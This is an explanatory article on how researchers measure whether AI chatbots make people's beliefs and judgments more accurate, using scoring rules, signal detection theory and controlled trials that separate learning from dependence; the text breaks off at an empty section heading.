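# Measuring whether AI assistance makes people's beliefs and judgments more accurate over time

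## What does it mean for an AI to improve someone's beliefs?

People now ask AI chatbots whether a news story is true, what a symptom might mean, or how likely a war is to end by spring. To find out whether this makes people more accurate, researchers measure how often they are right while using the chatbot, and whether they are better at working things out afterward without it. Researchers usually run experiments in which people answer questions, some with an AI and some without. The researchers already know the answers or, for forecasts, soon will.

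For example, in the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged captioned news pictures in sets of four, two genuine and two fabricated. One fabricated item reported violent clashes in San Francisco over California's ban on same-sex marriage. Participants first marked each item real or fake on their own and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They then discussed it in up to nine exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to Google results and instructions to persuade them to change their first answer if it was wrong. After the conversation they rated the item again, and at the end of the session they judged some unseen headlines without the chatbot. Everyone did this at weeks 0, 2 and 4, and there was no comparison group without the AI.

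Suppose a participant, Dana, marks the San Francisco picture as real, talks to the chatbot, and changes her answer to fake. Her new answer is correct, but she could have changed it for quite different reasons.

She may have clicked "fake" just because the chatbot gave that answer, without taking it in. If someone mentions the clashes a week later, she may well remember them as something that happened.

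Or she may really have stopped believing in the clashes. In that case she has a corrected belief, and she will answer correctly about that event next week without the chatbot. Rani and colleagues could check for this because they included two headlines from the previous session in each later one. But a corrected belief covers only one claim, so it won't help her judge the next fabricated picture.

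That requires her to get better at judging new cases. She may have learned that the shadows in such pictures often fall the wrong way, or that searching for the event takes ten seconds. The only way to find out is to test her on headlines she never discussed with the chatbot.

She may also just tend to go along with a confident speaker. If the chatbot had told her, wrongly, that a genuine photograph of the president was fake, she might have moved just as far. This is only a change of mind, but it looks like an improvement whenever the AI is right. It would be hard to spot in the headline study because the researchers ran 55 items through their system beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so moving towards the chatbot nearly always meant moving towards the truth. Distinguishing the two requires cases where the AI argues for something false.

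Changing someone's mind about one claim can also affect how they judge others. If Dana becomes suspicious of everything, she will reject every genuine headline as well as every fabricated one. Researchers therefore often measure *discernment*, which *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) defines as the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Dana would score zero because she would believe no headlines of either kind.

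### Where the question comes from

Concern about how help affects the people who receive it long predates chatbots. Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in automated plants, whose job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual and cognitive skills, but these deteriorate when automation leaves operators few chances to use them.

In education, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while people work with it, from effects *of* a technology, the "cognitive residue" that remains when they work without it. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between performance and learning. During a lesson one can observe only performance, and according to *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of that literature, performance is often an unreliable guide to whether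 anything lasting has changed. For example, a driver can follow a satnav to a friend's house a dozen times without a wrong turn and still get lost without it.

Research on decision aids contributed a standard experimental set-up, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as the judge-advisor system. An advisor, now an AI, makes a recommendation, and a human judge then decides. Measuring what the judge retains from the exchange requires a separate test.

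The newest strand of work considers how advanced AI affects what societies know. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposed testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to an AI about related ones. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research expect AI systems to increasingly pursue knowledge on their own and shape what everyone else knows. They think such systems could augment human judgment, but that badly aligned ones could cause "cognitive deskilling".

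### Beliefs, judgments and skills

"More accurate" means something slightly different for each of these.

A belief is an attitude to a claim, and it comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria more strongly than she believes that Vienna is more populous than Budapest. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a *credence*, and experimenters usually ask for it as a percentage.

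A judgment is a decision or a classification. It normally rests on a belief, but the two can change by different amounts. Suppose Dana marks a picture as fake whenever she thinks it is more likely fake than real. If a picture is fake, a conversation that raises her confidence that it is fake from 55% to 99% improves her belief a good deal but doesn't change her judgment. A shift from 49% to 51% would barely change her belief but would flip her judgment. Judgments also depend on the stakes, so a doctor may sensibly order a scan for a tumour that she thinks is only 5% likely. Rani and colleagues collected both the real-or-fake answer and the confidence, which is good practice because either alone can miss a change in the other.

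A skill is the ability to get judgments of some kind right, case after case. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the long dispute over whether knowing how is just a matter of knowing enough facts. Experimenters can mostly set that dispute aside, but they have to measure beliefs and skills differently. They can ask people directly what they believe, but to measure a skill they have to observe what people do over a number of cases. Pan and Bjork (2020) expect learning to support both *retention*, keeping what one has learned over weeks, months or years, and *transfer*, applying it beyond the situations in which one learned it. An AI could easily teach Dana a fact about San Francisco that she remembers for decades but never applies to anything else.

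### What to compare with what

A hypothetical study helps distinguish the main terms. For a month, 200 people judge whether headlines are true, half with a chatbot and half without. Everyone then takes a test on new headlines without help. On its own, the chatbot judges 90% of headlines correctly.

| Share of headlines right | Chatbot group | No-AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the month, alone | 60% | 60% |
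| During the month | 82% (with the chatbot) | 63% (alone) |
| After the month, new headlines, alone | 61% | 66% |

*Assisted accuracy* is how often people are right, or how close they come, while they can use the AI. For the chatbot group it is 82%, which is 19 points higher than for people working without AI (63%) but eight points lower than for the chatbot alone (90%). To end up below the chatbot, the participants must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Both comparisons are legitimate, since the first shows whether the AI helps the person and the second shows whether the person adds anything to the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets the benchmark for a human and an AI working together at the accuracy of whichever does better alone, which here is the chatbot's 90%.

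*Unassisted accuracy* is how often, or how nearly, people are right when the AI is not available. It rose from 60% to 61% in the chatbot group, but reached 66% in the no-AI group after a month of checking headlines by hand. The chatbot group therefore missed most of what practice would have taught them, a loss that comparing their scores only with their own earlier scores would not reveal. The *lasting effect* of AI use is the change in unassisted accuracy that the earlier use caused, measured against similar people who did not use it. In the example, it is minus five points.

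*Dependence* means doing well with the AI but worse without it than similar people who never had it, as the chatbot group does at the end of the month. Establishing dependence requires a comparison with people who never had the AI, not just a drop when it is removed, because nearly everyone does worse without a good adviser and may still do no worse than if they had never had one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments with 1,222 participants that make this comparison in arithmetic and reading comprehension. The headline study has no such comparison group, so a change in its participants' unassisted accuracy between week 0 and week 4 could come from the chatbot, practice, boredom or a harder draw of headlines.

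Comparing the same people at two dates is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a correction lasts. If Dana believed at the end of week 0 that the clashes had not happened, asking her again at week 2 shows whether she still believes that.

*Reliance* is how often a person's final answer follows the AI's recommendation. The obvious measure, how often the two agree, is misleading, since people agree with an AI on many questions without any influence from it. Guo and colleagues therefore count only the cases where the AI and the person's own answer differ:

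reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ own answer)

Suppose Dana judges 100 headlines before seeing the chatbot's verdicts, and the two agree on 80. On the other 20, she switches to the chatbot's answer five times, so her reliance is 25%. Her final answers match the chatbot's on 85 of the 100 headlines, but that figure overstates her deference because it includes the 80 on which they agreed from the start.

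Whether 25% is too little depends on how good she and the chatbot are. If reliance is graded by its outcome, following the AI counts as appropriate only when the AI turns out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that this makes the grade a matter of luck, and proposes grading the strategy instead. In this sense, *appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is more likely to be right than the person is, and not otherwise. Someone who follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and happens to get a wrong answer, has been unlucky, and it seems odd to call her gullible. But if the AI is more likely to be right on every headline, this standard recommends always following it, and that is the basis of the case for deferring to AI and never learning to check headlines.

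*Persuasion* is belief change towards the position the AI argues for, whether or not that position is true. Measuring it requires people's credences before and after the conversation, and preferably a comparison group that talked to the AI about something else, since answers drift when people answer the same question twice. It doesn't require knowing whether the position is true, which is part of why, as Forethought points out, it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been persuaded of something true.

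### How the experiments work

The imaginary month with the chatbot compares "similar people", but making the groups similar is difficult. People who choose to check the news with an AI may be more careful than people who do not, or less confident, or younger. Any of these differences could affect their scores, a problem called *selection bias*. *Test, Learn, Adapt*, a guide for the British government by Haynes, Service and colleagues, uses a "back to work" programme to illustrate the problem. Those who sign up may be more motivated to find a job than those who stay away, so the programme will look better than it is. Also, if the economy is growing, more people will find work with or without the programme.

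A *randomised controlled trial* deals with both. In the guide's example, researchers randomly divide 2,000 eligible people into two groups of 1,000. One group gets the new programme, and the other, the *control group*, gets the usual support. Motivated people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and the growing economy lifts both, so a difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce must come from the programme. The interpretation depends on what the control group gets, because a chatbot that helps more than no help at all may not help more than a search engine.

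Even when access to an AI is randomised, people still choose how much to use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) let people ask an AI for help with logic puzzles whenever they wanted. People who ask a lot may be the ones who were already struggling, so comparing heavy and light users would reintroduce selection bias. Wu and colleagues therefore varied the cost of a request, which changed how much people used the AI for a reason unrelated to their ability. They also gave people puzzles before, during and after the period with AI, and used a statistical model to estimate each person's initial ability separately from how it changed.

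Even in a well-run trial, researchers have to decide which participants to exclude, which of several scores counts as the main one, and when to stop collecting data. If they decide after looking at the results, they may, without any dishonesty, settle on the choices that give a striking finding. *Preregistration* is meant to prevent this. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan in a public repository before they see the outcomes, and then report every analysis they planned. They can still explore the data further, but readers can tell the exploratory analyses from the planned tests. A vague plan gives less protection. If it names a questionnaire but doesn't specify how to score it, researchers can still choose the scoring after seeing the results.

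Finally, studies use different scales, so five points on a headline test are hard to compare with two marks on an algebra exam. A *standardised effect size* expresses a difference relative to how much people's scores vary. The most common is *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score is from its group's average. If scores on the final headline test have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, the five-point gap between the groups is a d of 5/12.5 = 0.4. Cohen's d is slightly too large in small samples, so *Hedges' g* multiplies it by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. This reduces 0.40 to 0.38 with 20 participants but makes almost no difference with 200.

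By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens (2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*) calls these values arbitrary and warns against applying them rigidly, since a small effect on something like suicide can matter a great deal. He also mentions a more intuitive way to express an effect, as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 makes that chance about 61%, where 50% would mean no difference.

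When a study compares the same people at two dates, some researchers divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. This is usually smaller than the standard deviation of the scores, because people who score high the first time tend to score high again. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, a five-point change that would be 0.40 by the ordinary formula becomes 0.63. The effect size from a before-and-after study can therefore be much larger than the one from a trial with a control group, even if the difference is five points in both.

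## How is the accuracy of a belief scored?

So far Dana has earned a point for each headline she judges correctly. That works for judgments, but it gives her the same score whether she is 55% or 99% confident. The 99% belief is much closer to the truth when she is right and much further from it when she is wrong.

Counting right answers can also reward people for knowing only what usually happens. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Tornadoes are so rare that he would have scored higher by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

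### Scores that reward honesty

Asking for a probability solves the first problem, but some ways of scoring it encourage people to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose Dana is 70% confident that a headline is true, and her penalty is the gap between the probability she states and the outcome, coded 1 for true and 0 for false. If she says 70%, she expects a 70% chance of a 0.3 penalty and a 30% chance of a 0.7 penalty, which averages 0.42. Saying 100% lowers her expected penalty to 0.30, the minimum possible, even though she is only 70% confident.

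A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive. A rule is proper if people can never expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Counting right answers is proper but not strictly so, since Dana can expect the same mark whether she says 51%, 70% or 100%.

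The best-known strictly proper rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". For a true-or-false claim, the *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the claims. If someone believes a claim with probability q but reports p, the score they should expect is

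q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. Dana, at 70%, now expects a score of 0.21 if she reports her real credence and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

A perfect Brier score is 0. Someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Halving a score on that scale makes it comparable with modern ones.

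The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that a person gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is −ln(p), where p is that probability. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a claim is true, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.980, and someone who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and the penalty for someone who gave it no chance is infinite. In an experiment with a slider from 0 to 100%, a single participant who drags it to the wrong end would make the group's average penalty infinite. Researchers who use the logarithmic score therefore have to exclude the endpoints or cap the penalty.

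Whether the Brier score or the logarithmic score is better depends partly on what people will do with their beliefs. A doctor may order a scan based on a 5% chance of disease, while an editor may want to be 95% sure before publishing. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper score implicitly weights these thresholds for action. The Brier score weights them all equally, whereas the logarithmic score gives a threshold of 5% or 95% about five times the weight of one at 50%. The logarithmic score therefore makes more sense when the difference between "unlikely" and "almost impossible" matters a lot.

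With either rule, the average score also depends on how hard the questions were. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same questions. If people consult a chatbot mainly about difficult claims, they may score worse with it than without it even though it helps. Researchers sometimes adjust for difficulty with a *skill score*, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the person's score to that of a simple reference forecast. But skill scores are generally not proper, so it is safer to assign the same questions to people with and without the AI.

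### Calibration and discrimination

A poor Brier score can mean that someone's confidence is wrong, or that they can't tell true claims from false ones. In 1973 Allan Murphy, who also wrote the tornado history, split the score in a way that separates these:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, researchers group a person's answers by the probability stated. Suppose group k contains n of the N answers, all with stated probability P, and a fraction f of its claims are true. Across all N claims, the fraction true is F. Then:

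reliability = sum over groups of (n/N)(P − f)²
resolution = sum over groups of (n/N)(f − F)²
uncertainty = F(1 − F)

"Reliability" measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. It is zero if 70% of the claims that a person calls 70% likely are true, and likewise for every other probability the person gives. Resolution measures how far the person has sorted the claims into groups that differ in how often they are true. Uncertainty depends only on the share of the claims that are true.

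Suppose Dana sees 100 headlines, half of them true. She gives 50 of them a 90% chance of being true, and 35 of those are true. She gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 15 of those are true. A chatbot then tells her that she is overconfident, so she changes every 90% to 70% and every 10% to 30%. The last row of the table shows what would happen if a different chatbot helped her tell true headlines from false ones.

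| | Stated probability (share actually true) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana alone | 90% (70%), 10% (30%) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| With the chatbot that lowers her confidence | 70% (70%), 30% (30%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| With the chatbot that helps her tell headlines apart | 90% (90%), 10% (10%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Without help, Dana scores no better than someone who says 50% every time, because the penalty for her overconfidence cancels out the benefit of her knowledge. The first chatbot improves her *calibration*, the agreement between her confidence and how often she is right, but not her *discrimination*, the ability to give true claims higher credence than false ones. She ranks the headlines in the same order as before and still puts 70 of them on the right side of 50%.

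The first kind of help is real but much easier to provide. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the reliability term equals the improvement a person would get from replacing each stated probability with the share of claims given that probability that were true. A researcher with Dana's past answers could do that with a lookup table. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert similarly argue that statistical correction can always repair a weather model's reliability but can't add resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) explains that good calibration doesn't require knowledge of the individual claims. If half the headlines are true, Dana can be perfectly calibrated by saying 50% to all of them.

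The decomposition needs a lot of answers. If Dana states a different probability for each headline, every group contains a single claim that is either true or false, so she appears to have sorted the claims perfectly. Researchers usually merge nearby probabilities into bins, but then Murphy's three terms may not add up to the actual Brier score. Even with sensible groups, the sample overstates how well a person would score after recalibration, according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*. In a study like the month-long headline experiment, where people judged four items at a time, researchers would have to pool answers from many participants, which can make an overconfident person and an underconfident one look well calibrated together.

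### Becoming more suspicious

When people answer only "true" or "false", researchers can separate discernment from general suspicion with *signal detection theory*. The theory assumes that each headline feels true to some degree, and that a person answers "true" when this feeling exceeds a cut-off, the *response criterion*. True headlines tend to feel truer than false ones, but some false headlines feel truer than some true ones. *Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between how true the two kinds of headline feel on average, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell true headlines from false ones.

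Researchers calculate both from the *hit rate* H, here the share of true headlines that a person believes, and the *false-alarm rate* F, the share of false headlines they believe:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The criterion c is negative for someone who leans towards "true" and positive for someone who leans towards "false".

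In the table below, Dana sees equal numbers of true and false headlines and becomes steadily more suspicious of all of them.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines rejected | All headlines right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 84% | 50% | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| More suspicious | 50% | 84% | 67% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Very suspicious | 16% | 98% | 57% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A researcher who tested her only on false headlines would see her accuracy rise from 50% to 98%, even though she hasn't become any better at telling false headlines from true ones and by the end rejects most of the true ones. A test that includes true headlines can also mislead if most of the headlines are false. If 80% were false, the first increase in suspicion would raise her overall accuracy from 57% to 77%.

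Discernment, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is a better measure because it counts both kinds of headline, but bias still affects it. It is 34 points in the first two rows and 14 in the third, although d′ doesn't change. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists it among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias.

This distinction has changed how researchers interpret some misinformation studies. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, browser games that show players how people produce misinformation. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made people call everything false more often without improving discrimination. By contrast, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of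 Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. The larger sample favours the second result. Both analyses needed true headlines as well as false ones to distinguish better discrimination from greater suspicion, so a study of an AI fact-checker also needs true headlines that are well matched to the false ones.

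Changing the criterion can be the right response. If Dana moves to a website where most stories are fabricated, or if believing a false story would have serious consequences for her, she should demand more evidence. Her criterion may also depend on whether a story suits her politics. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* treats "myside bias", a readiness to accept claims that suit one's own side, as a separate reason for believing falsehoods. An average over all headlines could hide this bias.

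d′ is independent of the criterion only if the feelings of truth follow bell curves with equal spread for true and false headlines, which true-or-false answers alone can't confirm. It also becomes infinite when someone believes every true headline or rejects every false one, which happens often in a short test. Stanislaw and Todorov describe an alternative for people who rate their confidence. Researchers plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off and measure the area under the curve. This area is the chance that a random true headline gets a higher rating than a random false one, which is about 76% when d′ is 1 and the bell curves have equal spread.

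### Scoring "I don't know"

An ordinary test gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so people should always guess. This is a serious defect in studies of AI, because a chatbot may change how willing people are to admit they don't know.

The simplest remedy is to ask for a probability. Someone with no idea whether a claim is true can say 50% and get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the answer. But they may have some idea how often claims of that kind are true. Brier showed that a forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best by always stating how often the event happens. If only 10% of the headlines are true, a person who says 10% every time scores 0.09 on average. Researchers who convert "I don't know" to 50% would miss this knowledge.

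If participants choose an answer, researchers can give one point for a right answer, give zero for "I don't know" and subtract k points for a wrong answer. A person whose chance of being right is p then has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) from answering, so they should answer when p is above k/(1 + k). With k = 1 they should answer if they are more than 50% confident, and with k = 3 only if they are more than 75% confident.

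The penalty for wrong answers can determine whether an AI seems to help. Suppose people without the AI get 60 questions right and 40 wrong, while people with it get 40 right and 10 wrong and skip 50. The AI group is right on 80% of the questions it attempts, compared with 60% for the other group. With no penalty, the AI group scores 40 points and the other group 60, but with a penalty of one point per error (k = 1), the AI group scores 30 and the other group 20. Researchers should therefore set the penalty in advance and tell participants what it is. They should also report both how many questions people attempted and how many of those they got right, because a group can raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions.

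### When nobody knows the answer yet

Researchers need to know what is true to calculate any of these scores. For forecasts, they can wait for the outcome, as in ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Waiting gives the most direct evidence of accuracy, but it is slow and favours questions with clear answers in the near future. Researchers also need many questions, because if an event happens, a forecaster who said 90% gets a better Brier score than one who said 70%, even if 70% was the more reasonable estimate.

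A quicker method is to compare people's beliefs with those of experts. Where experts have good evidence and mostly agree, moving towards them is probably an improvement. But this measures agreement, so it penalises anyone who is right before the experts are. Chatbots have also learned from much of what experts have written, so a conversation with one could bring someone closer to the expert view on every question, and the method would count this as improvement even where the experts are wrong.

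Researchers can also look for contradictions. If Dana thinks a ceasefire by spring is 60% likely and no ceasefire by spring is 55% likely, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Coherence checks like this can reveal an error but not the correct answer, and passing them is weak evidence of accuracy because a conspiracy theory can also be consistent. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests whether a language model's successive predictions fit together rather than whether they are correct.

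Another way to test beliefs is to check how they change. If Dana expects to be more confident tomorrow that a ceasefire is coming, she already has a reason to be more confident today. New evidence may raise or lower a rational person's credence, but the average of its possible future values must equal its current value. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a test of rational updating that doesn't require knowing the right answer or what evidence people saw. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and uncertainty at credence p as p(1 − p). For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In one of their examples, a person starts with a 25% credence that two coin tosses will both land heads. If the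 first toss is tails, the credence falls to 0, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, all of which is gone after the second toss.

Someone whose credence swings back and forth without settling has too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin found an average of 20% too much movement among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. In simple settings, overreacting to news or forgetting what one already knew produces this pattern, while confirmation bias and underreaction produce too little movement. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a US survey of wage expectations and found that movement was 5.18 times the uncertainty reduction. Random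 errors in people's answers also add movement, although Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that these errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. In a trial of an AI, a control group that answers the same questions on the same dates would help show how much of the movement is noise.

Researchers have recently applied the idea to AI models themselves. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fitted a line that predicts the change in a model's stated belief from its initial belief:

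change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief

For a rational reasoner, the slope β₁ should be zero. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 mostly had positive slopes, so the higher their initial belief, the more it tended to rise as they reasoned. The human forecasters showed excess movement, which is the opposite fault because it means that credences tend to drift back towards 50%. On questions with known answers, models with steeper slopes also had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the test measures something related to accuracy, at least in models. In 2026, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applied both tests to AI agents rather than people and tried to correct for noise in the agents' stated beliefs.

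Both tests can miss the kind of influence a persuasive chatbot might have. Augenblick and Rabin's test cannot detect any error in a change that starts from 50%, so everyone would pass even if a chatbot moved all undecided people to 75% on true and false claims alike. The slope in He and colleagues' test would be zero if a chatbot raised everyone's credence by ten points regardless of where they started. Checking the average change would catch that shift, but only over many unrelated claims, because everyone may have a good reason to move the same way on a single claim. People can also pass by ignoring the evidence altogether, because if their beliefs never change, there are no predictable changes to detect.

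## How can an experiment separate learning from dependence?

A scoring rule measures how accurate people are on one occasion. To find out how an AI affected their accuracy, researchers need several measurements, some with the AI and some without, and a comparison group of similar people. Most of this design comes from older research on learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) adapts it to AI tools that help people check claims.

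### The design, step by step

Everyone starts with a pre-test, such as judging 20 headlines without AI. Randomly assigned groups can still differ by chance, and the pre-test measures that difference so researchers can adjust for it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says researchers should give the pre-test before assigning anyone to a group. People who already know they will get an AI may not try as hard on it.

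Chance then decides who gets the AI, which removes selection bias.

In the practice phase, both groups work through the same headlines for the same length of time, one with the AI and one without. The control group needs to practise too because people often improve just by doing a task. In the logic-puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, participants who never asked the AI for help solved the puzzles substantially better in the last phase than in the first.

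Participants next take a test without the AI, on headlines that none of them have seen. Removing the AI shows what people can do on their own, and using new headlines prevents them from answering from memory. Trattner distinguishes near, intermediate and far transfer. If Dana practised on pictures of protests, another protest picture would be near transfer. A protest story that she has to check against official records would be intermediate, and a health claim that calls for the same checking strategy would be far. The new headlines might happen to be easier than the old ones, so researchers should rotate the sets, with some people taking as a pre-test the set that others take at the end.

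Finally, researchers test people again after a delay, because what people remember an hour after practice may soon fade. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, or longer for studies of repeated use at work or in school.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, came close to this design with 211 students at Middlebury College in spring 2025. After a pre-test on an unfamiliar topic such as gene editing, the students had up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay. A randomly chosen group could use AI, with a GPT-4o account open on their screens, while the control group could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took one test immediately and another a week later, both without help. The students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3% on the first test and 3.9 points higher than its 50.0%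 on the second, though the second difference is less certain (p = 0.068). Both tests covered the topic the students had studied, so they measured retention more than transfer.

### What a study misses if it stops early

Suppose two groups both score 60% on the pre-test. During practice, the AI group gets 80% of headlines right with the AI's help. Two weeks later it gets 58% right alone, while the control group, which practised without AI, gets 66%. Researchers who stopped after practice would report a 20-point gain for the AI group. If they ran the later test without a control group, they would find a 2-point drop but miss that the AI group scored 8 points lower than people who had practised without AI.

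| When the study stops | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After practice | AI group with the AI, against its own pre-test | 80 − 60 = +20 points |
| After the delayed test, no control group | AI group alone, against its own pre-test | 58 − 60 = −2 points |
| After the delayed test, with a control group | AI group alone, against control group alone | 58 − 66 = −8 points |

All three numbers are correct, but only the last measures the lasting effect. A researcher who stopped after practice could accurately report a gain of 20 points but would miss the loss. A researcher who ran the delayed test without a control group would probably conclude that the AI had done little harm, because six of the eight points are practice gains that the AI group missed.

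Many published studies seem to stop at the first row. Deng and colleagues combined 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools in education and found a large average benefit (g = 0.7). In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2025), Yan, Greiff and colleagues think the benefit probably reflects success at the immediate task rather than learning. According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), an essay on how educators measure learning, nine of the 51 studies that contributed to the estimate let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

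Someone who will always have the AI may still care more about the 20-point gain than the eight-point loss. As Trattner points out, a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. The loss matters if people will sometimes have to judge without the AI, or have to notice when it is wrong.

### What the control group gets

The control group determines which question the study answers.

| The control group gets | Question |
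|---|---|
| An unrelated activity | Is practising with AI better than not practising? |
| The same practice without AI | Does the AI add to what practice teaches, or replace it? |
| Web search | Should people who already look things up switch to AI? |
| A textbook | Do people learn more from a conversation than from reading? |
| A human tutor | Can the AI do a teacher's job? |
| A weaker AI | Do better models teach more? |

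The same AI can look useful or useless depending on what it is compared with. In an example of Trattner's, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The lasting effect of the AI is then ten percentage points compared with no practice and zero compared with ordinary practice. The AI group learned something, but no more than they would have learned by practising on their own.

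A weaker AI is a convenient control because both groups have a chatbot and neither feels left out. But if both chatbots stop people from practising, both groups will do equally badly afterwards and the study will find no effect. A comparison with a human tutor can hide a benefit, since an AI that teaches less than a good tutor may still greatly help someone who doesn't have one.

A "no AI" control condition is also becoming harder to define. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026). One noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so the benefit of an assistant is always relative to some earlier tool. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so even a web-search control may include some AI unless the researchers turn the summaries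 off.

### Giving wrong advice on purpose

Researchers can't tell whether people know when to trust an AI if the AI is always right. Suppose an AI judges 80% of headlines correctly, and Dana accepts every verdict, so she also scores 80%. Omar gets 90% right when the AI is right and 40% right when it is wrong. He scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, which is also 80%. On a subject where the AI was right only half the time, Dana would fall to 50%, while Omar would fall to 65% if his two rates stayed the same.

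To see this difference, researchers have to report separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. The AI's own mistakes will tend to fall on difficult headlines, which people also find difficult. If Dana misses an error, she may have trusted the AI too much, or the headline may have been too hard for her anyway. Trattner therefore recommends varying whether the advice is right independently of how hard the item is. For each headline, researchers can prepare a right verdict and a wrong one, with equally polished explanations, and randomly choose which one each participant sees. They can then compare people's answers to the same headline after right and wrong advice.

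If the AI gives wrong advice during practice, the later test can also show whether people apply its bad reasoning to new headlines.

The method has drawbacks. If half the advice is wrong, participants will soon notice and stop trusting an AI they might trust in daily life. At a more realistic rate of 20%, someone who judges 30 headlines sees only six wrong verdicts, so the study needs more people. Mistakes that researchers write may also be easier to spot than the ones a real model makes. And since the researchers are deliberately misleading people, they should use low-stakes claims and correct the errors afterwards.

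### What can go wrong

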